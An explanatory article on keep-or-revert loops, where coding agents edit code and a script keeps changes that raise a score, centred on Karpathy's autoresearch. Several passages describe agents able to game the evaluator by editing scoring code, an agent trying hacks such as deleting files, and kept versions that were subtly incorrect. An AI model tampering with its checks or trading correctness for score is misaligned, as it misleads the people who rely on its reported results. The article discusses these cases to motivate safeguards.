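# Keep-or-revert selection of code changes proposed by AI agents

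## What a keep-or-revert loop is

A keep-or-revert loop is a method for improving a program automatically. A coding agent (a language model that can read and edit files and run commands without a person approving each step) changes the code. A script then runs the changed program and scores it. If the score is better than before, the change is kept; if not, it is reverted. The cycle repeats, often hundreds of times and often overnight. Since March 2026, engineers have used these loops to speed up model training, software builds and GPU code.

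An example from particle physics shows all the parts of the loop. Tracking software has to find, for every point in a large set, all the other points within a fixed distance. Ju (2026), in *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, gave a program for this search to off-the-shelf coding agents and asked them to make it faster. The test event had 271,663 points. In one run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started from a version that took 307.9 milliseconds. It tried having a group of GPU threads work together on each search, but that version took 537.6 ms, and the agent discarded the edit. It also tried collecting the neighbours in any order and sorting them at the end. That version took 292.5 ms and passed the core correctness test, which under the rules of the run was enough to make it the new starting point. The agent built on this small 5% gain, and its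 fastest version took 207.3 ms by the time a usage limit ended the run after 92 minutes.

### The parts

The *incumbent* is the current best version of the code, and the next change starts from it. A *candidate* is the incumbent plus one proposed change that has not yet been kept or reverted. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a test of research agents on medical tasks, instructs the agent to make "ONE focused change" per round. If five changes are made together and the result gets worse, nobody knows which one caused it, and reverting all five also discards any that helped.

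The *score* is the number the loop tries to improve, such as running time (lower is better) or accuracy (higher is better). Scores can be compared only if they were measured under the same conditions. Ju's two Claude Code runs began from identical source code on the same model of graphics card, yet the starting version took 360.3 ms in one and 307.9 ms in the other, possibly because of different software versions. That gap is about three times the gain from the sorting edit.

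The code that runs a candidate and computes its score is the *evaluator*. Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, describe one for database software that runs correctness tests, measures throughput and delay, and records memory use and cache hits to help in choosing the next design. Normally the agent may not edit the evaluator, because the quickest way to a better score would be to rewrite the code that computes it. In *TDAD* (2026), where a loop improves a tool that helps coding agents avoid breaking existing code, the evaluation script is read-only and has a checksum, a digital fingerprint that reveals tampering. *Auto-MD-bench* lets the agent write its own scoring script, but the final judgement comes from a hidden test.

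A *gate* is a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet whatever its score. Ju's gate required the fast search to return the same neighbours as a brute-force comparison of every pair. In *TDAD*, the gate is a suite of unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of the code) that runs before scoring. The loop immediately reverts any candidate that fails, which saves a benchmark run.

The *acceptance rule* determines from the scores whether a candidate is kept. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, treats this rule as what defines the algorithm, because search methods share the steps of propose, evaluate and accept, and changing the last step gives a different method. If θ is the incumbent, θ′ is the candidate and M is a score where higher is better, the *greedy rule* accepts θ′ if M(θ′) > M(θ) and rejects it otherwise. Simulated annealing, an older alternative, is designed to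 accept a worse candidate sometimes.

Even near-greedy loops differ in how they handle changes that leave the score equal. *SwarmResearch* (2026), a system that coordinates many coding agents, instructs its agents to undo these changes. *TDAD* keeps them "to allow exploration". Undoing them at least prevents edits with no measurable effect from accumulating in the code.

When the score comes from data, the loop scores candidates on the *validation set*. The *held-out set* is data that the loop never uses for a decision, so that somebody can use it afterwards to check whether the improvement is real. Li had an agent write rules for telling malignant breast tumours from benign ones. Of the 569 samples, 341 were for the agent to study, 114 were for validation and 114 were held out until the end. In one run the agent cut its list from eleven rules to nine. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98.2% on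 the samples it had studied but rose from 95.6% to 97.4% on the validation set, so the loop kept the shorter list.

The same check is possible for a speed-up, although a speed-up has no dataset in quite this sense. Ju ran the finished search program on a different model of GPU, and most of the gain carried over. The program ran 1.38 to 1.50 times as fast as the original library there, compared with 1.58 times on the GPU that the agents had used for tuning.

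### The procedure

Written out, the whole loop fits in ten lines.

```
incumbent ← starting code;  best ← score(incumbent)
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate ← incumbent + one change from the agent
    commit candidate
    new ← score(candidate), or "fail" after a crash or a missed gate
    if new is better than best:
        incumbent ← candidate;  best ← new
    else:
        reset the files to incumbent
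    write the change, the score and the decision in the log
```

Only the third line needs a language model, and an ordinary script could do the rest. But people often put the whole procedure into the agent's instructions and have it do the bookkeeping too, as *SwarmResearch* and *Auto-MD-bench* do. The user has little to specify. In Autoloop, a version of the loop from GitHub Next, the user writes a file that states a goal in plain English, lists the files the agent may modify, and gives a command that outputs a number.

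Version control makes it easy to keep or undo a change. Git, the version-control program that most programmers use, can store a snapshot of a project's files (a *commit*) and later restore the files to that snapshot (a *reset*). Either operation usually takes a moment, however large the edit. Scoring is the slow part. Zheng and colleagues needed roughly four hours to measure one candidate across its test configurations. An agent can therefore rewrite half the program on a hunch and, if the hunch is wrong, lose only one round of evaluation and the tokens spent on the edit. The order of steps varies a little, but this doesn't change which version is the incumbent. The agents in *SwarmResearch* commit first and reset after a bad score, while Ju's agents commit a variant only after it has turned out faster.

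The log has to be stored where the reset does not affect it, or the record of a failure is erased along with the failed code. GitHub Next keeps its log on a separate branch of the repository. A reset restores only the files that git tracks, so if a candidate installed a package or filled a cache, those changes remain and the next candidate runs under slightly different conditions.

Commits can also serve as the agent's memory. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), each iteration is a new session in which the agent has no memory of earlier conversations and starts from the code and notes in the last commit. A time limit forcibly ends the session, and any work the agent has not committed by then is lost.

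After a failed change, the next candidate starts from the best version so far and not from the last one tried. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, states this most clearly. The setting is a set of simulated social dilemmas, such as a game in which ten players want to pick apples but somebody has to clean the river before more will grow. One language model writes strategies for the players. A coding agent, in the outer loop, edits the prompts, feedback and helper functions which that model works with. Call the best configuration so far $c^*$ and its score $J^*$, with higher scores better. In round $j$ the agent receives the code of $c^*$ and the history of earlier rounds, and proposes $c_j$, which scores $J_j$. The rule is then:

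$$\text{keep } c_j \text{ if } J_j > J^* + \tau, \text{ otherwise restore } c^*.$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets how large an improvement has to be to be kept. Gallego's runs used $\tau = 0$, which is the greedy rule. After a rejection, git restores the files of $c^*$, and the agent builds $c_{j+1}$ from them.

Suppose the incumbent scores 10, a bad edit lowers the score to 7, and the next edit adds one point to whichever version it is applied to. An agent that builds on its last attempt ends up with 8, while one that first reverts to the incumbent ends up with 11.

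A loop can discard failed code and still keep a record of it. In Gallego's loop, the history holds the exact edit, score and verdict for every earlier round, so the agent can see what it tried and how each attempt turned out. Gallego scores each configuration on random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a game) and calls these seeds held-out. But the scores decide which changes the loop keeps, so the seeds serve as a validation set, and an independent check would need new ones.

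Building on the best version also means that each kept change sets a new score for later changes to beat. Later in the run described at the start, Ju's agent tried removing a shortcut in the distance calculation and got 268.8 ms, which was 39 ms faster than the original program. The agent still rejected the change as slower because an earlier edit had already reached 253.0 ms.

### From hill climbing to coding agents

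Keep-or-revert loops are much older than language models. Hill climbing, a standard optimisation method, starts with any solution, changes a small part of it, and keeps the change if the result is better. For example, it can shorten a delivery route by swapping two stops and keeping the swap if the new route is shorter. In the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed a family of methods in Berlin called evolution strategies, which Rechenberg's group later applied to problems such as the design of aircraft wings. The simplest, called (1+1), randomly mutates one parent to produce one child and keeps the better of the two. This is a keep-or-revert loop in which the parent is the incumbent, the child is the candidate, and a random-number generator takes the place of the agent.

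Random mutation works well on a list of numbers, such as the measurements of a wing, but poorly on program text, because most random edits to a program produce something that will not run. Language models avoid this problem by proposing edits that a programmer might plausibly make. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, used a language model to generate new program variants, and AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) finds that both share the same core, in which a language model repeatedly modifies something to raise a score that a verifier provides. Both systems maintain a population of programs, whereas the keep-or-revert loop has a single incumbent.

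One of Li's experiments compared a language model agent with random search at tuning sixteen settings for training an image classifier. Of thirty random combinations, 60% failed catastrophically, with accuracy below 15%, compared with none of the agent's roughly 25 proposals. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage because the experiment changed settings rather than program text, and random search draws each combination afresh instead of altering a good one.

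By 2025 coding agents could also run unattended for long stretches. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) traces this to that year's "Ralph Wiggum" loops, in which agents produced more than a thousand commits overnight. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small repository in which one agent edits a language model's training code and keeps or discards each change by its score. The pattern spread within days, mostly to people who were not training models. An engineer at the e-commerce company Shopify had asked an agent directly to make a slow software build faster, but the result did not build. The engineer then set up a loop that kept changes if they reduced the build time, initially 19.1 seconds, and discarded them if they increased it or caused a crash. Among other things, the agent found that one step was processing 580 files when only 105 needed it, and the build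 became 65% faster. The engineer manually rejected hacks the agent tried, such as removing many files.

The company's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, ran a variant on Liquid, its twenty-year-old template engine. Willison (2026) reports 93 commits from around 120 experiments and a 53% improvement on the benchmark, with 974 unit tests to catch breakage. Many of the edits were tiny. One stored the text forms of the numbers 0 to 999 in advance, which saved 267 small memory allocations per page render. Lütke called the result "probably somewhat overfit", meaning too closely fitted to that benchmark.

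### Why people call it a ratchet

The best measured score in a keep-or-revert loop works like a ratchet. It can improve but not get worse, because the loop undoes every worse change. Specialists in local search, the family of methods that includes hill climbing, had long known about this property. Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Revise Step-by-Step*, point out that a search can stop at any moment and return a result no worse than it had earlier, "by simply caching the best solution found so far".

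A loop can store the best version found so far without working from it. In the hill-climbing method of Lyu and colleagues, the model writes several revisions per round, and the next round starts from the best of them, even if it is worse than the version before it. The working version can therefore get worse, although the stored best version cannot. A keep-or-revert loop with the greedy rule always works from the best version found so far.

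The name describes only the measured score. Zheng and colleagues gave an automated research loop 50 US dollars to build a fast key-value store, a simple kind of database. The store was fast, but it lost updates, so data that a user had saved could disappear. The requirements, written in ordinary English, were incomplete about consistency and did not rule out the agent's design.

Ju's main run had a milder case of the same problem. Its fastest version took 260.3 ms and passed the original test suite. A later audit found that this version added up distances in a different order, and that the resulting rounding differences changed which points near the edge of the radius counted as neighbours. The corrected version takes 267.8 ms.

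## Karpathy's autoresearch, step by step

Karpathy's *autoresearch* repository applies the loop to training a small language model. The plan is to let an agent experiment overnight and wake up to a log and "(hopefully) a better model" (Karpathy, 2026). The agent works on a cut-down, single-GPU version of nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a small chat model cheaply.

### The three files

Only three files matter. The human writes the agent's instructions in ordinary English in program.md. The agent edits train.py, about 630 lines of Python with the model, the training loop and the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights). Each candidate is a new version of this file. Nobody edits prepare.py. It downloads the text and trains the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units (*tokens*) that the model predicts. It also contains the evaluator, the function that computes the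 score.

The agent may change almost anything in train.py, including the number of layers, the learning rates and the optimizer, but almost nothing outside it. According to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses the repository as a test task for research agents, the agent may not change the time budget, the length of text the model reads at once, the amount of validation text, the function that loads the data or the scoring function. The agent also may not install new packages.

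These limits are only instructions, though. Karpathy recommends running the agent with all permission prompts disabled, and an agent that can run any command can also edit prepare.py. It could also change the reported score by editing train.py, which calls the scoring function and prints the result. *TDAD*'s read-only script with a checksum is stricter.

The human improves program.md. Karpathy deliberately kept the default version bare and expects people to find out over time which instructions lead to the fastest progress. That would be a slower loop around the first one, in which a person makes the edits.

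### One cycle

At the start of a session, the agent and the user agree on a name, usually the date, and the agent creates a git branch for it, such as autoresearch/mar5. The agent then reads the files, checks that the data is there and creates a log with only a header row. The first run uses train.py unchanged to set a baseline score.

Suppose the agent now wants to halve the batch size, the amount of text that the model processes between two updates of its weights, from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. This is a real example. It is the first change on the list of kept improvements in Karpathy's chart of an early session, which Garry's List's *karpathy just turned one gpu into a research lab* reproduces. The agent edits the setting in train.py, and the rest of the cycle comes down to a few commands:

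```
git commit -am "halve the batch size"
uv run train.py > run.log 2>&1
grep "^val_bpb:" run.log
git reset --hard HEAD~1      # only if the agent rejects the change
```

The first command commits the candidate. The second trains the model and saves all the script's output to a file. Karpathy insists on using a file because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a night of training output would leave no room for anything else. The third command extracts the line with the score.

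Each training run lasts five minutes of wall-clock time, not counting start-up and compilation. Karpathy expects about twelve experiments an hour and about 100 overnight. The limit is the same whatever the agent has changed, so a larger model gets fewer updates. Halving the batch helped because it allowed more updates in the five minutes.

Karpathy points out that a clock-based limit makes results from different machines impossible to compare. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) started from Karpathy's default settings on a newer GPU, an H200, and measured about 0.991. Karpathy's agent started one session at 0.9979. The gap of 0.007 is a quarter of the improvement that agent then made overnight.

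Before advancing or resetting the branch, the agent adds a line to the log, results.tsv, with the commit's identifier, the score, the peak memory use, a status and a short description of the idea. If the new score is lower, the branch advances and the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the agent resets the branch to where it was. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), which adapts the loop to combining economic forecasts, uses the same order and explains that this preserves the record if something interrupts the session right after a run.

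The status is "keep", "discard" or "crash", so the log includes failures as well as successes. Karpathy instructs the agent not to commit the log to git, so the reset doesn't change it. The branch's history contains only the changes the agent kept, so a reader needs the log to find out how many ideas failed.

### Crashes and timeouts

If the score line is missing from the output, the run has crashed, and the agent reads the last fifty lines to find the error. Karpathy leaves the next step to the agent's judgement. If the cause is a typo or a missing import, the agent should fix it and run the script again. If the idea itself is broken, or a few attempts to fix it have failed, the agent should log a crash and move on. The agent also kills any run that takes longer than ten minutes and treats it as a failure.

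Running out of GPU memory is a common failure, and its frequency depends on the model behind the agent. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, where an agent edited train.py directly, running out of memory ended 19% of runs with a 0.8-billion-parameter model, 12% with a 27-billion-parameter model and 5% with Claude Opus 4.6. Each of these failures took less than thirty seconds, while a bad idea that trains without errors takes the full five minutes.

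Karpathy tells the agent to log a score of 0.000000 for a crashed run, which has no real score. This is an odd choice because lower scores are better, so a script that sorted the log by score would put the crashes at the top. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) adapts program.md for a system that builds medical imaging models at a doctor's request, and replaces the zero with "nan", the usual code for a missing number. Ferreira and colleagues recorded 100 for crashes, far worse than any real result, so that the conventional optimisers in their comparison would learn to avoid settings that run out of memory.

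The cycle then repeats until a person interrupts it. Karpathy tells the agent never to ask whether it should continue, since the human may be asleep. An agent that runs out of ideas should reread the files, combine earlier near-misses or try something more radical. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, relays an analyst's description of program.md in which the instructions also cover when to stop looping and report, but the time limits apply to single runs, not to the loop. Zhao and colleagues added a limit of thirty rounds.

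### Validation bits per byte

The score, val_bpb (validation bits per byte), measures how well the trained model predicts text it was not trained on. A lower score is better.

At each position in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability $p$, the model's loss there is $-\ln p$. This quantity is the *cross-entropy*, and its unit is the nat. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a token that the model thought nearly impossible costs a lot. For a validation text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that is $B$ bytes long, the score is

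$$\text{bpb} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}{\ln 2 \cdot B}.$$

The sum is the total loss in nats. One bit is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, so dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the total to bits, and dividing by $B$ averages it over the length of the text.

A suitable compression program could use a model that scores 0.9979 bits per byte to store the validation text in about an eighth of its original size, because plain text takes up eight bits per byte.

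Most training programs instead report the average loss per token, which changes with the vocabulary, the set of tokens the tokenizer can produce. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict.

Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens, and a model predicts them with an average loss of 2.77 nats, for a total of about 693 nats. Another tokenizer cuts the same passage into 200 tokens, and a second model predicts them with an average loss of 3.47 nats, for the same total. Both models gave the whole passage the same probability, and both score 1.0 bits per byte, because the passage has 1,000 bytes with either tokenizer. The second model's loss per token is 25% higher only because the same total is divided among fewer tokens.

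The agent cannot change the tokenizer, because it is defined in prepare.py, which the agent may not edit. The freedom to change it matters more to people who adapt the repository. For small computers, Karpathy suggests reducing the vocabulary from 8,192 tokens to 4,096 or fewer, perhaps down to the 256 possible bytes.

Bits per byte does not, however, correct for some text being easier to predict. When nanochat switched to a new dataset in March 2026, Karpathy noted in *Leaderboard*, the project's record of its fastest training runs, that the new scores were not comparable with the old ones.

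### The simplicity rule

Karpathy's instructions in *autoresearch* include a "simplicity criterion", so the agent should not keep every change that lowers the score: "A small improvement that adds ugly complexity is not worth it." For example, a gain of 0.001 is probably not worth keeping if it takes twenty lines of hacky code, but definitely is if it comes from deleting code. The agent should also keep a change that hardly moves the score but makes the code much simpler.

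The case for the rule is that every kept change becomes part of the incumbent, and all later edits have to work around it. Karpathy holds people to the same standard. Under the contributor notes in *Leaderboard*, a speed-up may be turned down if the code is "gnarly" or much longer than before. But the rule can also discard small gains that add up, since 28 gains of 0.001 would equal the agent's whole overnight improvement from 0.9979.

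Karpathy gives no formula for weighing lines of code against bits per byte, so the agent has to judge each case, and two agents could decide differently about the same candidate. He also sets no fixed limit on memory. Some extra use is acceptable for a meaningful gain, but a dramatic increase is not. Memory is a gate, in the sense used earlier, only if the GPU runs out of it.

So autoresearch does not quite follow the greedy rule. The agent can reject a candidate that beats the incumbent and keep one that only equals it. It can even keep one that is slightly worse. If it accepts a change of "about zero", it may keep a version that scores 0.0002 worse because the code is thirty lines shorter, and the next candidate then has a slightly easier score to beat.

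One fork of *autoresearch*, for Apple computers, allows the score to worsen by much more. Its agent may keep a version that scores up to 0.003 worse if it trains more than 25% faster. This seems to count speed twice, because a faster program fits more training into its five minutes and the score already reflects that.

Zhao and colleagues shortened the rule to a couple of lines, which still tell the agent to keep simpler code that performs equally well. In their description of the method, however, they write that the system discarded every change that did not improve the score, including ties. The difference is small, but anyone comparing keep rates between loops needs to know which version the agent followed.

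### What the first runs achieved

In an overnight session dated 8 March 2026, Karpathy's agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a reduction of 0.0282 or 2.8%. Part of that reduction came from changes that had worked in an earlier session, among them the smaller batch and a ninth layer, which the agent applied first. It spent most of the night on other ideas, and made some of its more interesting finds in weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, and in the weights' starting values.

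Other people have had smaller gains from the same task. Ferreira and colleagues ran a code-editing agent three times with each model, giving each run 24 hours of GPU time. With Claude Opus 4.6, the best score averaged 0.9770, down 1.4% from the starting point of about 0.991 (lower is better). With the 0.8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.9910, almost no improvement. The loop was the same in both cases, and its success depended on the quality of the proposed changes.

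Kahn also reports that Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, tried autoresearch on a model trained on internal company data, asking for better quality and higher speed. Lütke reported a 19% performance gain after 37 experiments overnight. This result is hard to compare with the others because a single percentage covers both goals, and a model that nobody has tuned carefully has more room to improve.

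Karpathy's best-known run was longer. Over about two days, Kahn writes, the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. If those 20 are all that it kept, the keep rate was

$$\frac{20}{700} \approx 2.9\%,$$

or one change in 35. At twelve experiments an hour, that is one improvement roughly every three hours.

The keep rate was much higher in the early session shown on Garry's List, where the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, or 18% (slightly less if the 15 include the unchanged baseline, which is on the list). Most of the kept changes adjusted existing settings, which is partly why critics dispute whether autoresearch is more than automated tuning. One of the kept changes, a 5% warmup, did not help again when the agent tried it in a later session. Part of the difference in keep rates probably comes from the starting point. The two-day run improved nanochat itself,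 which Karpathy had been tuning by hand since at least January, so the easy gains were mostly gone. A larger share of a longer run also comes after the agent has used up the obvious ideas.

*Leaderboard* credits the two-day run to "a private version of autoresearch", not the public repository, working on a 12-layer nanochat model. The set-up may also have differed, since 700 five-minute runs in sequence would take 58 hours without overhead, which is closer to two and a half days. The private version may have used shorter runs or more GPUs, or "two days" may be a loose figure.

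This run is more convincing than the overnight scores because Karpathy then applied its changes, which came from a 12-layer model, to a model with 24 layers. *nanochat* has a public leaderboard for "time to GPT-2", the time eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. To beat it, a model must score above 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI's original training took 168 hours and cost about $43,000. The agent's changes cut nanochat's time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a reduction of 10.9%. At the price Karpathy uses, about $3 per GPU-hour, the 1.80-hour run costs roughly $43.

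The new code reached about the same validation score as the previous record in 11% less time, mostly because it trained on less text. The improved program learned more from each token, so Karpathy could cut the training tokens per model parameter by 8.4%, from 9.5 to 8.7. He did not go lower because the validation score, at 0.71808, was by then only just better than the previous record's 0.71854.

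The CORE score improved more, averaging 0.2690 over five runs of the new code, compared with 0.2571 over seven runs of the old code, only four of which had passed the threshold. Testing a larger model on tasks unlike the validation score is a reasonable check that the agent had found real improvements and not just quirks of the small model. But this check tested the 20 changes only as a package, so some of them may do nothing, or even a little harm.

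The leaderboard also shows how the agent's work compares with what people had done in the weeks before:

| Date in 2026 | Hours to GPT-2 level | Main change | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | starting point | |
| 2 February | 2.91 | lower-precision arithmetic | 4.3% |
| 5 February | 2.76 | larger batch | 5.2% |
| 3 March | 2.02 | new dataset | 26.8% |
| 9 March | 1.80 | the agent's changes | 10.9% |

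The agent's package saved about twice as much, in percentage terms, as either of Karpathy's February changes, and a second round later brought the time down to 1.65 hours. But the largest improvement by far came from the new dataset, which a contributor found after Karpathy had tried several others without success. An agent following the public program.md could not have made that change, because the data is handled in prepare.py, which the agent may not edit.

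## How the agent chooses the next change

Even a 630-line training script allows far more edits than anyone could test at five minutes per experiment, so the agent has to guess which edit is worth trying. It bases that guess on its prompt and on what its language model learned in training.

### What goes into a proposal

The short prompt that Ferreira and colleagues wrote for their code-editing agent contains the goal, the complete text of the best train.py so far, the results of earlier experiments and the best score (lower is better). The rules that follow are much like Karpathy's, with a warning about running out of memory and advice to learn from failures as well as successes. The model answers with one line about what it changed and why, then a complete new train.py.

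Other loops vary this method. Gallego also gives the agent the source code of the simulated games, so it can work out how they reward the players. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system for larger training jobs. Its prompt always includes the best code in full but only the most recent summaries of earlier rounds. If progress stalls, a stronger model adds a single strategic instruction.

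People can also steer the proposals. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), an engineer can give the system a research plan that lists changes to avoid, such as combinations of input data that the finished product could not use. If the engineer gives no guidance on what to explore, the agent chooses its own directions based on the code, the training settings and earlier experiments.

The model also uses knowledge from its training that isn't in the prompt. Ferreira and colleagues built a hybrid called Centaur, in which a language model can overrule a conventional optimiser, CMA-ES, on 30% of trials. CMA-ES samples settings around a centre and moves the centre towards good results. On trial 136 of one run, it suggested a batch of 133,143 tokens and long-range attention in every layer, so that each token could draw on all the text before it. The language model changed the batch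 to 131,072, a power of two, which suits GPU hardware. It also switched to short-range attention, which saves memory, and raised a learning rate. These settings gave the best score of the run up to that point. CMA-ES could have found them only by trial and error, because it works with numbers and scores and has no information about what a setting does.

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, express this difference in two pairs of equations. In round $t$, a conventional optimiser has an internal state $s_t$, such as the centre and width of the region it is sampling. It produces a candidate $x_t$ from that state, gets back a result $y_t$, and updates the state with a rule $U$:

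$$x_t = f(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t, y_t).$$

In a language model, the weights $w$ stay fixed for the whole run. New results only go into the prompt $p_t$, which the surrounding software $g$ puts together:

$$x_t = f(w, p_t), \qquad p_{t+1} = g(p_t, x_t, y_t).$$

A language model can make good guesses from the first round, while a conventional optimiser starts with no knowledge of the task and adapts to it. But the language model interprets every result with the same weights, even on a task that its training covered badly.

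### Language models against random mutation

Random mutation changes a program without regard to its purpose. In *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution*, Liu and Marquardt (2026) tested how much a language model improves on this by replacing the source of the changes and keeping the rest of the search the same.

One search edits Python programs that construct quantum error-correcting codes, which protect information by spreading it over many error-prone qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. At each step, a changed program generates 60 candidate codes, and a fixed evaluator scores the five most promising. One score was $kd^2/n$, which is higher for codes that protect more qubits' worth of information ($k$) against more simultaneous errors ($d$) with fewer physical qubits ($n$). In separate runs, the score was based on the error rate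 of a simulated circuit.

Random mutation redrew the numbers a program builds its codes from, and sometimes also changed the underlying mathematical structure. Hill climbing did the same, except that in one kind of step it made one to three small edits to the parent program's best code. Each method ran five times per score. The language models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna, which Liu and Marquardt tried at three levels of reasoning effort. Every run started from the same eight programs and lasted 500 steps.

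Every language-model run beat every random-mutation run on both scores. The two Sol models also beat every hill-climbing run on both. At high and extra-high effort, Luna beat every hill-climbing run on $kd^2/n$, but on the circuit score it only came near the top of the hill-climbing range. Hill climbing also did better than random mutation, so some of the language models' advantage over random mutation comes from making small edits to something good.

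The gap over hill climbing is harder to interpret. Each language-model configuration ran only once per score, so how much its result would vary is unknown. The language models also did much more work in 500 steps than a hill climber did, because they wrote programs that did a lot of searching of their own. On $kd^2/n$, the programs from the GPT-6.1 Sol run used 59 hours of processor time, compared with less than 0.1 hours for a hill-climbing run, and the whole search took 15.7 hours instead of about 3.5. Extra computing can't fully explain the gap, though, because GPT-6 Sol's programs used only 7 hours and still scored higher than Luna's, which used 12 or 13 at the higher effort levels.

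The models also had far more information. Their prompts included the parent program's results, the best score for every combination of structures tried so far, and up to nine other successful programs. The search kept an archive of up to 120 programs, whereas a keep-or-revert loop keeps only one, so the result is only indirect evidence about such loops.

A model that answers questions well does not always search well. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning and finding equations to fit data. Models that did equally well in a single attempt often had very different results after thirty rounds of search. How often a run improved on its best result explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as single-attempt ability did. This is partly circular, since a run that improves more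 often will usually end up higher. More surprisingly, the novelty of a model's proposals did not predict success. The models that searched well made small changes near solutions that already worked, while the weaker ones moved away from them. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Staying close to the best version

The same habit can also get a search stuck. Redko and colleagues tested three language models on problems where knowing code didn't help. Each model had 50 guesses to find the lowest point of an unknown mathematical function, and was given only the permitted range and the results of its earlier guesses. *Coverage* is the share of the permitted range that the guesses explored.

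| Problems | Coverage, language model | Coverage, CMA-ES | Wins, language model–CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented formulas | 35% | 45% | 82–18 |
| 100 based on physical systems | 22% | 71% | 40–60 |
| 48 standard tests, two variables | 26% | 37% | 26–22 |
| 48 standard tests, five variables | 20% | 41% | 13–35 |

The figures are averages over the three models. The invented formulas have many low points, so a search that moves downhill from almost any starting point does well. In the physical problems, the best points are isolated, and a search has to explore widely to find them.

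In another test, Redko and colleagues gave each model ten random points on a simple function and asked for five more. Each model's next guess was always closest to the best of the ten, not to the most recent. Telling the models to act as Bayesian optimisers, which deliberately try regions they know little about, made no difference.

Making small changes to the incumbent works well at the start of a keep-or-revert run. New code usually has several faults that a small edit can fix, and the agent finds them without wasting runs on radical changes. Each success leaves fewer of these easy improvements. Later, the next gain may need a different design, or two changes that only help together, and an agent that keeps adjusting the incumbent is unlikely to reach it. The greedy rule makes this worse because it also rejects any first step that lowers performance.

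Ferreira and colleagues restricted one agent to 14 numerical and categorical settings of the autoresearch script, and its proposals barely changed from one to the next. With every setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average distance between consecutive proposals was 0.057, compared with 0.413 for TPE, a conventional tuner that models which settings have given good results. Only 1% of the agent's runs exhausted the GPU's memory, compared with 56% for random search. But the agent's best score averaged 0.9904, hardly better than the starting point of about 0.991 (lower is better), while random search reached 0.9873.

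Exploring more widely is not enough by itself. Redko and colleagues also put the language models inside a tree search, which raised coverage to between 79% and 96%. But the tree search did worse than the plain language model on all four sets of problems, because it used its tries to explore and rarely followed up on a good region. Zhang and colleagues also found that novel proposals helped only when the search stayed concentrated around good solutions.

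Prior knowledge can mislead in code as well. Redko and colleagues asked models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, and then improve them over five rounds of feedback. The share of working kernels generally rose in CUDA, the usual language for this, but fell in TVM IR, a much rarer one. On one set of kernels, gpt-oss-120b went from 33% to 44% correct in CUDA and from 65% to 35% in TVM IR, although the TVM version had started from a correct program. A loop with a revert step would have kept the working kernels, but it would still have spent compute on the failed attempts. The two tasks also differed in form, so familiarity with the language may not explain the whole gap.

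The models also tended not to adapt a kernel to the size of its data. They reused a few familiar values for the kernel's internal dimensions, and three combinations accounted for up to 78% of the matrix-multiplication kernels. For some data sizes, these values made the code up to 1.76 times slower than the best choice.

### Memory of past attempts

An agent that stays near the incumbent is also likely to repeat a failed idea unless it can see what it has already tried. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which uses a loop to design prediction models that are easy to interpret, keeps this record in a simple spreadsheet file that lists each attempt's name, basic idea and scores.

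The autoresearch agent logs every experiment, as the lesson *Karpathy's Autoresearch* confirms. Bob (2026), in *Karpathy's autoresearch has no memory. Here's what we added*, mistakenly claims that the log lists only the changes the agent kept, but also describes a different loop that did lack a record of rejected edits. That loop was improving gptme, an open-source coding agent, and each new session started with only the current code. Once the easy gains were gone, the agent cycled through similar changes that did not work. At one point it kept editing the data pipeline to fix a failure caused by a parsing bug elsewhere.

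Karpathy's log gets harder to use as it grows, because after a few hundred experiments the agent has to find the relevant failures in a long list of short descriptions.

### Comparing ideas before running one

Most loops test the first idea the agent proposes. The agent can instead propose several ideas and test only the most promising, which saves time if a language model can tell good ideas from bad ones before seeing any results. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) measured whether language models can make this distinction.

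AutoSOTA is a system that tries to improve the code behind published machine-learning papers. In its public logs, 70% of the changes in the first two iterations helped, but only 43% did from the sixth iteration on. The average gain shrank from 3.6% to 0.3%.

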